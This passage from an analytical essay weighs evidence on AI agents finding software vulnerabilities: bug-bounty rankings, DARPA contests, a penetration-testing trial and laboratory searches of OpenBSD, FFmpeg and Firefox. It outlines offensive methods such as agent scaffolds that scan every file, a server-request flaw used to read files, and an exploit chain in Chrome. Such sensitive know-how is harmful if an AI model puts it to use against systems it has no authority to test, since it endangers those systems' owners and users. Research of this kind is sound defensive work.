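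Prins told CyberScoop that systems like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, and gave XBOW's score as around 17. This appears to be its Impact score, which HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines as the average reputation earned per bounty, from 0 to 50. Since an above-average bounty earns at least 25 points and the smallest earns 10, a score of 17 means that more than half of XBOW's bounties counted as average or worse for the programme that paid them. (A programme's first ten bounties count as low automatically, which pulls the score down a little.)

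Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's profile and saw mostly "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, thought the flaws varied widely in impact but were all fairly easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. This is to be expected, because XBOW's output has to pass through validators.

In a forum discussion of the announcement, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, one commenter wrote that most programmes pay little and attract few leading hunters, who prefer prestigious work such as new attack techniques. Another user looked up XBOW's results by company and found that 22 of its 24 closed reports at Disney were valid, compared with only 3 of 43 at AT&T. Other users said Disney pays no bounties, while AT&T pays up to $5,000. That money may have already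 drawn hunters to AT&T and left little to find, but AT&T's programme also covers fewer sites and excludes more kinds of flaw, and either difference could produce many rejections.

*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, is the harshest account. It says XBOW had earned under $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, well below what professional hunters earn, and that most of the programmes it reported to were unpaid. It also cites a colleague's finding that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. He or she took that figure from the ranking's category filter while XBOW was still listed, and it is hard to check because most of the reports are private. De Moor acknowledged that the bounties had not covered the cost of running the system.

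XBOW's staff answered some of these criticisms. Dolan-Gavitt replied in the forum that every report came with executable proof, unlike the reports of invented flaws that were already wearing out free-software maintainers. This addressed the concern that the reports were junk, but not the concern that the targets were easy. De Moor rejected the idea that the finds were basic and promised harder examples, which XBOW published in July. In one, the system found that it could make a server send requests but couldn't see the replies, and it used this to read the server's files one byte at a time. The company introduced another by calling the AI "incredibly relentless in its pursuit", praising its persistence more than its brilliance. These few hand-picked cases prove that the system could do more than the simplest work, but they are little evidence of what the typical report among a thousand was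 like.

The forum commenter who doubted the ranking still thought the result mattered, because easy flaws are very common, consultants check for them inconsistently, and top researchers don't want the job. If that is right, finding these flaws cheaply is valuable even if it doesn't impress experts.

### Rankings after the split

Human hunters complained about competing with a company, and HackerOne agreed to change the ranking. Prins announced the plan in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, and HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* introduced separate listings for individuals and "AI-powered collectives". Viewers can now filter the ranking by these categories and by whether programmes pay. Another company like XBOW would appear among the collectives, and viewers could see how it performed on paying programmes.

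HackerOne has other measures that give less weight to volume. Its *90 Day Leaderboard* multiplies a hacker's reputation by their percentiles for accuracy and impact, so submitting many minor reports helps less. Its *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program* gives 3 points for a low-severity flaw and 15 for a medium one, whereas the old rules gave 7 for either.

The split separates companies from individuals, but individuals use AI too. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* reports that much the same freelancers topped the rankings in early 2026 as before XBOW. Its author took this as a sign that AI had not taken over, and had the impression that these freelancers still did most of the work themselves. The rankings can't confirm that impression, because they list people who run an agent all night alongside people who work by hand.

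### XBOW and its rivals in 2026

XBOW stopped trying to climb the ranking in August 2025 and turned to testing customers' software before release. In March 2026 it announced $120 million in new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion (XBOW, 2026).

Its most impressive result came that August, outside HackerOne. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws in Chrome into an attack that ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Google paid $250,000, its top reward and more than six times what XBOW had reportedly earned on HackerOne. Under HackerOne's rules, the same report would have been worth at most 57 points.

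Dolan-Gavitt built the chain in six days with agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for about $40,000. He estimated that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. The six days followed months of preparation, including an earlier chain that took two months. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit, while the researchers picked targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. The work was elite, but an expert and agents did it together, so it doesn't show what either could have done alone.

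Smaller teams have done well too. Joseph Thacker, a bounty hunter, had once guessed that AI systems could find "maybe" 1% of the flaws on a well-defended site, mostly simple ones. He then built a system with a partner known as JD, who works full time as a cardiologist. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) count 126 reports in the first half of 2026. Programmes had accepted or were still reviewing 77, had closed 35 as duplicates and had dismissed 14. Of the 126, 70% were rated high or critical, about twice XBOW's share a year earlier. Duplicates made up 31% of the reports they count as real, almost the same as XBOW's 32%.

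The developers report that the first version gave up on a target after about 20 minutes, so they made it follow up weak signs for hours. Later passes sometimes proved that something an earlier pass had dismissed was exploitable. This persistence wasted money on sites with little to attack, until they added a second agent to decide when to move on. About 80% of the raw findings were false. A third agent, whose only task was to disprove findings, cut that to about 60%.

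The biggest gain in quality came from keeping the system logged in. Many of the serious flaws were behind the login, where the system could test whether one user could reach another user's data. Some of these come close to the flaws that depend on an application's purpose, which Prins had described as very hard for AI to find. A newer model also mattered. Thacker and JD write that their agents only sped up their own work until Anthropic released Claude 4.6, after which the agents began finding flaws independently. It is not clear that more hours of searching with the older model would have had the same effect.

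PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, describes a small test that shows the effect of coverage more clearly than any bounty record. The researcher Eddie Zhang had several AI systems look for an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours without finding it, and leading models found it on some runs but not others. A model running on local hardware found it every time, because a simple script made it read every file in turn. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file, so the difficulty was in getting to that file, at least for this one flaw in one program.

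Other companies have entered the market. Bugcrowd launched its own testing agent in July (SiliconANGLE, *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paid the startup Hacktron AI $6,500 after it used Anthropic's Claude to help break into employee accounts and reach an internal code repository, according to Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*.

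Kara Sprague, the CEO of HackerOne, which sells access to human hackers, still sees a place for people. She said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that AI finds familiar flaws at scale but is less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but many of those researchers use AI, so the rise doesn't show that unaided people are keeping up with AI. Sprague declined to say how long the human advantage would last.

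### Skill and volume in one score

XBOW's first place is good evidence that it can find flaws on live websites, which laboratory tests can't establish. It competed with thousands of people, and companies with no stake in its success accepted 433 new flaws that it reported.

The ranking is poor evidence of the system's skill on any one site, because a system with a low chance of finding a bug on each site can still outscore a better hunter by testing far more sites. Separating skill from volume would require knowing how many sites XBOW tested and how often, but its published account gives neither number.

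The ranking doesn't show the limits of the system's skill either. XBOW concentrated on particular kinds of flaw and picked targets for the best return, under rules that awarded 7 points for almost anything valid. Even a system that could find harder flaws would have had good reason to look for the same easy ones. The record therefore supports the view that XBOW ranked high because it searched widely, but doesn't establish whether it could also have found harder flaws.

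## Controlled comparisons: DARPA's competition and a trial against human testers

A contest can separate skill from volume better than a bounty ranking can. Organisers who plant the flaws know how many there are, and they can limit how often a system tries by setting a budget. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two such contests for machines. A Stanford-led team has also compared AI agents with professional testers on the same live network.

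### A machine among human teams in 2016

The first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in August 2016 with a final between seven machines. Each machine had to exploit flaws in its rivals' copies of custom-written programs and patch its own copies, without human help. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million.

Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that any finish "save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15 with 72,047 points, less than 2% behind the team above it and 37% behind the winners, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016).

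ForAllSecure's chief executive, David Brumley, also advised the winning human team. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) credited people with intuition about where to look and creativity in inventing new kinds of attack, and machines with brute force, precision and scale. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs. Symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given part of a program, found the rest. Precision sometimes beat intuition, as when the human team suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem did so in a fraction of a second.

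Brumley's university group had also run Mayhem on all 37,391 programs available for Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that gave control of a command line, at $21 per exploit. Searching many programs was already cheap years before language models could read code well, so it can't be the whole reason that AI systems' results improved so much in 2024 and 2025.

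### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software written in C and Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues studied the final using the seven finalists' code and the organisers' database in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026). They had unusual access but were not outsiders, since they include organisers and members of three competing teams, among them the winner.

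The organisers wrote most of the final's planted flaws by hand, as variations on old vulnerabilities, so that models could not have memorised them. A system received either a whole program or a recent change to one. It scored up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It could earn more by judging whether a static analysis tool's warnings were right, and by matching the inputs, patches and warnings that concerned the same flaw. Slow answers earned as little as half the points, and a system that gave many wrong answers lost part of its score. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

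All seven systems ran many fuzzers at once. Six also had language models write starting inputs for the fuzzers. On the photo site, a model might read the caption code and write a short script that produces messages with false lengths, which a fuzzer would then vary thousands of times. Five systems had agents that read the code and tried to build an input that would trigger a bug. Those teams also gave the agents' failed attempts to the fuzzers, hoping that random changes to an input that nearly worked would cause a crash.

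### Why the final has two success rates

The semifinal in August 2024 used five programs, including the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems also found a real bug in the database SQLite, which inspired Google researchers to search SQLite with their own agent.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 (first reported as 70) |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%, first reported as 77%) |
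| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%, first reported as 61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The two success rates for the final, 77% and 86%, both count the same 54 flaws found. Andrew Carney, who ran the programme, put the number of planted flaws at 70 in the slides that announced the result, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which makes the rate 77%. After a review, the competition's administrator settled on 63, and the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86%. The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. DARPA's announcement wrongly describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched.

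The rise from 37% to 86% partly reflects changes to the contest. The final used projects already set up for Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and teams ran their own computing instead of working in the semifinal's restricted environment. Also, 30 of the 63 planted flaws were each in a recent code change of at most about 1,400 lines, which narrowed where the systems had to search. Better models presumably helped too, but the results don't show how much each factor contributed. The totals also combine every team's finds. The winning system submitted 43 valid proofs, too few to account for all 54 flaws found.

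DARPA's figure of about $152 is the average cost of a successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a matched set. Carney gave total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, excluding duplicates. Duplicates probably explain much of the gap, since one team, Lacrosse, sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. That figure includes the cost of patching and of seven teams searching the same code.

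### What language models added to fuzzing

To test what fuzzing alone could find, Zhang and colleagues ran parallel fuzzers on each vulnerable target three times, for up to six hours each time. The fuzzers triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, partly because Java programs tend to require inputs in stricter formats. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. Repeated automated attempts were therefore enough to find more than half of the planted flaws, while about a third needed something else, at least within six hours.

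Fifteen of those 22 were in challenges that supplied a recent code change. A model could read the changed lines, recognise the mistake and write an input to trigger it. Two teams also had fuzzers that steer towards chosen code, but these teams found no flaw in the changed code that all the other teams missed. Some of the 22 could be reached only with inputs that randomly altering data almost never produces, such as a valid PDF form, compressed data or text that fits a particular pattern. The systems could work out the rules for these inputs from the source code and write inputs that followed them.

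Reading the code, like the stored knowledge that the Ptaceks describe, raised the chance that any one attempt would succeed, in some cases from almost zero. This may not have required insight, since the organisers had modelled most of the flaws on known ones. The evidence that reading helped is also indirect, because Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the systems without the language models, and they acknowledge that longer fuzzing or a different fuzzer might have found more flaws.

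The teams missed nine planted flaws. Fuzzing alone could reach two of these, and neither approach found the other seven. Two flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool, required an input that would still be correct after several steps of scrambling or encryption, and a model's small errors add up over such a sequence. Most of the others were in a single test of the PDF library PDFBox and made the program hang or run out of memory. One easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach deeper flaws, so running them longer didn't help. No system tried patching that hang to get past it, though a person might well have done so.

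### Why good techniques scored badly

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, and the security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, were competitive early on, but their scores flattened after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis program whose compiled test files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only parallel fuzzing and basic patching agents could have finished in the top three if it ran reliably.

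Theori also lost points for wrong answers. Before that penalty, it scored higher than Trail of Bits, but only 32% of its counted patches were correct. DARPA's rules thus discouraged high-volume guessing, which HackerOne's ranking barely penalized.

The automatic checks could reject valid proofs and accept bad patches. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded a valid proof. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the proofs for all 63 planted flaws. Experts judged 38% of the patches that passed the automatic checks to be wrong, often because they suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16% and 21% of the counted patches were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues had already found that programs written by models can pass their tests and still be wrong.

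### From planted flaws to real ones

Someone has to think of each planted flaw first, so a contest like this can't show whether AI would find a kind of mistake nobody had imagined. The final also scored only flaws that produced a crash or some other automatic alarm in a test program, which left out many errors in the rules about who may see which data. No human team took part, so we can't tell from the results whether experts would have found more.

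The flaws that nobody planted are better evidence of what the systems can do in ordinary code. DARPA initially counted 18 such flaws, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with at least one from every team. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had earned $830,000 and found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. Many people already test those programs, so the systems could do more than find planted flaws. But the teams proposed their own targets, and the 83 finds don't give a success rate without the number of attempts and false reports.

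This took further human work, because the teams had to make their systems accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven published systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted Atlanta's system to run locally and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered. As with GStreamer, some of these bugs may have been in code that the fuzzers never reached.

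### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of systematic coverage against human judgement. Ten security professionals and several AI agents had access to a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each had to find flaws, exploit them where this was safe, and report them. The professionals received $2,000 each and could work for up to ten hours over four days.

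The researchers built their own scaffold for the trial, called ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a list of tasks and hands them to sub-agents, running up to eight at once. Another part tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work so far and starts a new session, so it can continue for many hours. The researchers ran one version entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5. The other rotated several models as supervisor and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

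Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity.

| Place (of 15) | Entrant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
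| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent (a simpler scaffold), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, though with lower precision than most of them. The professionals submitted 71 reports in total, and 69 (97%) were valid. The second-place version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, almost exactly what an average American penetration tester earns. The $18-an-hour version came seventh.

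Scores added up over all findings, so a system could have ranked high by reporting many trivial flaws. The version of ARTEMIS that placed second instead averaged 10.6 points across nine valid findings, compared with 8.6 for the winner's thirteen. It outscored the winner on severity, 54 to 44, but trailed on difficulty, 41 to 67. Many of its findings, like many of the professionals', were unchanged default passwords, open file shares and outdated software. Finding these depends more on checking every machine than on ingenuity.

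Comparing the scaffolds gives some evidence that persistence helps. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 did about as well in CyAgent (46%) as in ARTEMIS (49%), so ARTEMIS apparently helped by keeping the model working across a large network, without making it much better at any single target. The models mattered too, since changing them within ARTEMIS raised the score from 53.2 to 95.2. Each of these scores comes from a single run, so some of the differences could be luck.

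### What the agents and the people missed

One professional noticed a directory server that might reveal user accounts, made a note to look at it later and never went back. When ARTEMIS found something similar, it sent a sub-agent to investigate at once while the rest of the work continued. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old Dell management server that none of the professionals could access. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS kept trying and, without needing any special skill, got in with a command-line tool that could ignore the problem.

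ARTEMIS had the most trouble with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS reported minor configuration errors in the same software but missed the serious flaw. It also reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. The best professionals were more likely to use one flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on.

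Lin and colleagues then tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find four flaws it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version one run of up to two hours at each of five hint levels, and it found every flaw at least once. It found one, a way to steal login details from a database, only with the strongest hint. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising promising patterns than carrying out attacks. This supports Brumley's view that intuition about where to look was a human strength, although hints also narrow the search and leave more of the two hours for the right target.

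### How far a trial with ten people can go

Ten people are too few for a meaningful statistical test, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. ARTEMIS finished only 5.2 points ahead of the third-placed entrant, less than the severity points for one critical flaw, so one more find could have changed the order. The professionals were also not an elite sample. Several had found serious flaws in widely used applications, but they rated their own hacking skill between 6 and 8 out of 10. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. People who follow a flaw deeper into a network might gain more from a longer test than an agent that reports it and moves on.

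The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial can't show whether ARTEMIS would have escaped detection. Tests of whole attacks on purpose-built networks are a better guide to that.

ARTEMIS may also have benefited from a human competitor's work. Lin and colleagues studied the third-placed entrant's run and drew on it when they designed a second version of the scaffold. If ARTEMIS's second-place run used that version, it relied partly on the judgement of a person who had already worked on the same network.

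Hacking contests compare AI with far more people, though on targets built for the contest. Anthropic entered its model Claude in a June 2025 contest run by Airbnb for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. It had solved no challenges in the qualifying round for DEF CON that April.

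Agents had improved by 2026. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang et al., 2026) reports a contest in which autonomous agents came second overall, ahead of most human teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* covers another event that year, run by the training company Hack The Box, in which the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. But 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, so only the other eight could indicate how well people did unaided.

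## Searches of important software by AI laboratories

AI laboratories have also used their models to search software that millions of people depend on. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in this software, unlike in contests, where the organisers choose most of the flaws in advance.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

In October 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero, which built the agent with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

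The search was a form of variant analysis. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then showed the agent a change, along with the programmer's description of it, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain unfixed. They thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a past mistake gives the agent a concrete theory to test.

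In the successful run, the agent (built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) read a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries and guessed that something nearby was wrong. Its first test failed because the researchers' copy of SQLite lacked an extension. The agent searched the code for a substitute, wrote a new query and crashed the program. The faulty function did not handle a special value, so it wrote outside the memory set aside for it. The flaw had little to do with the change the agent started from, and the agent explained the cause clearly only after the crash.

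Wide search played some part, since the researchers gave the agent a number of changes and didn't say how many runs failed. The successful run looks more like reasoning combined with stored knowledge. The agent formed a theory, hit an obstacle and got around it, and the researchers said it seemed to know SQLite better than they did.

Fuzzing had initially missed the flaw because one standard setup left out the part of SQLite that contained it, and another used an older version of the function. The researchers then ran a fuzzer on the right program, with the necessary keywords among its starting inputs, but it still didn't find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. That fuzzer works poorly on database queries, because most random changes make a query invalid. The team thought that a fuzzer written for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent. The agent's reasoning therefore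 replaced a great many random attempts, but better fuzzing may have been able to find the same flaw.

### One agent for each file

By early 2026, Anthropic's researchers no longer gave their models a past change to start from. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the file-by-file method that the Ptaceks regard as mostly pattern matching and brute force. Anthropic used this method with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners.

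The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while the photo site's caption code, which takes raw input from strangers, would get a 5. A separate agent then starts from each file, as in the script the Ptaceks described, but the highest-rated files go first. The agent reads the code, guesses at possible flaws and runs the program to test its guesses. A final check removes false reports and real flaws that would affect only a handful of users.

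XBOW's staff wrote rules for choosing promising websites. Here the model makes that judgement too, so the scaffold needs to contain less expert knowledge.

The best-documented search covered OpenBSD, the heavily audited operating system in which Ozment had found signs that flaws were running out. About 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, at an average of a few hundred dollars each. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have picked that run in advance. Someone who wanted only this flaw would have had to pay for the whole search.

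The flaw was in the code that tracks which pieces of data have arrived. One check was missing, which was normally harmless. A later step could fail only if a single number was both too low and too high at once. This apparently impossible case could occur because computers store such numbers in a limited space, so extreme values wrap around like an old car's odometer. Each mistake was of a well-documented kind, but it was hard to see that together they could cause a crash.

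Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video for much of the internet, during a search of several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement for its programme with partner companies, adds that automated testing tools had reached the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. The line goes wrong only when a single video frame contains an absurd number of parts, so reaching it again with ordinary videos achieves nothing. (Carlini and colleagues did not rate this flaw critical, and thought it would be hard to exploit.)

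Experts had examined both programs for years, which is evidence against the idea that AI succeeds only where nobody has looked. But the searches took hundreds or a thousand runs, so persistence and breadth still helped. The totals don't show how many of the thousand OpenBSD runs began in the right file. If only one or two did, the model had a good chance of finding the flaw from there, and most of the money was spent searching other files.

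### How many of the reports were real

Sanitizers make memory flaws easy to confirm. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers after testing Opus 4.6 proved to be real.

The later search was much larger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May under the same title as the launch statement, reports that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with Anthropic's staff handling a small number of cases, assessed 1,752 of these serious candidates:

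| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and high or critical as the model had rated it | 1,094 | 62.4% |

The model was better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity, since about three in ten of the real ones deserved a lower rating. But in a smaller check in April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who reportedly advises AISLE, objected that this figure meant little without a count of false alarms (Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*). The May assessment included such a count, but only for the reports that the firms examined.

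Those reports may not be typical. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities by late May and confirmed 90.8% of them. Echo, which compiled the figures, cautioned that the sample was unlikely to be random. The firms may have seen the best candidates first, and about 21,000 others had received no outside review.

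Help Net Security also counted only 97 fixes at that point. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, returned to the question five months into the project. By then Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed findings in 113 projects, and a larger number that were withdrawn or duplicates. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's updated claim that 91.4% of the findings were real. As with XBOW, duplicates may still be real flaws, so the withdrawn reports are the better reason for doubt.

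Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, the data-transfer tool. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports are too few to overturn a rate based on 1,752, but there is reason to expect lower precision in code like curl's, which many AI tools and people had already searched. When few real flaws remain, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, even if the model makes no more mistakes than usual.

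Lbath and colleagues gave Mythos Preview their highest grade for correctness, which they reserve for expert-level precision on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. They relied on the outside firms' figure of 90.6%, so any bias in the sample would also affect their grade.

### The same number of tries with a better model

Carlini and colleagues also compared models given the same number of attempts. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to full control over what the program does next.

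| Severity of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (simple crash) | 150 to 175 | 595 at tiers 1 and 2 |
| Tier 2 | About 100 | (included above) |
| Tier 3 | 1 | A handful at tiers 3 and 4 |
| Tier 4 | 0 | (included above) |
| Tier 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |

The number of attempts can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every model. The gap was also widest for the hardest work. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as the older models, but it took full control of ten programs, while the older models took full control of none. This result weakens the case that breadth and persistence are the main cause.

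Giving both models the same number of tries doesn't give them the same budget, because Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6 for the same amount of text. If the runs were of similar length, Opus 4.6 could have had five tries for the price of one. Five tries might have matched Mythos Preview on minor crashes, provided they didn't keep finding the same ones. They would have been less promising for severe crashes, since Opus 4.6 produced only one at tier 3 and none above it in 7,000 runs. It could still have had a small chance of a higher-tier crash on each run, so the comparison can't prove that it would never have produced one. The difference between the models also may not involve insight.

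A less controlled comparison, from Mozilla's Firefox browser, suggests the same thing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tests models on a common web flaw in which a visitor changes a number in a request and receives someone else's record. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by share of known flaws found, and a model that anyone can download beat it on both that measure and precision for $4.29 a run. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, warned that the comparison was uneven because it had scored Mythos by a different method and run it inside a product set up to look for many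 kinds of flaw at once.

### AISLE's thousand detectives

AISLE, which sells a competing system, argued for searching widely within days of the Mythos announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's chief scientist, Fort, argued that the advantage lies in the scaffold, not the model. Fort predicted that a "thousand adequate detectives" looking everywhere would find more bugs than one brilliant detective who had to guess where to look.

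AISLE's own record gave this some support. Since mid-2025, AISLE had used a range of models, none of them Mythos, to find 15 OpenSSL flaws with CVE records, including all 12 in a single security release.

Fort then tested small, cheap models on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per roughly 750,000 words of input, identified a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole chain of mistakes, another model identified part of it, and one classed the code as robust.

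AISLE had already done the searching for this test. Fort gave the models the faulty function itself, and for OpenBSD also a hint about numbers wrapping around. He acknowledged that their results were therefore an upper bound on what they would achieve in a real search. After a reader raised the issue, he also showed the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Of six models that had three tries each, only GPT-OSS-120b called the repaired code safe every time. Three reported a flaw every time, so their reports of a flaw in the original code do not show that they recognised it.

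Other companies then varied how much of the searching they did for the model. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models received the entire file containing each flaw, with eight tries apiece, and none identified either flaw correctly and completely. They did better when Semgrep showed them only the right function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a method between the two. The model first divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent then examined each piece, with permission to look elsewhere in the program. The results for the OpenBSD flaw show how much this mattered:

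| What the model received | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file (Semgrep, 8 tries) | 0 found | 0 found |
| The file in pieces (Vidoc Security, 3 tries) | 3 found | 0 found |
| The faulty function alone (Semgrep, 8 tries) | 1 found in full, 7 in part | 8 found in part |

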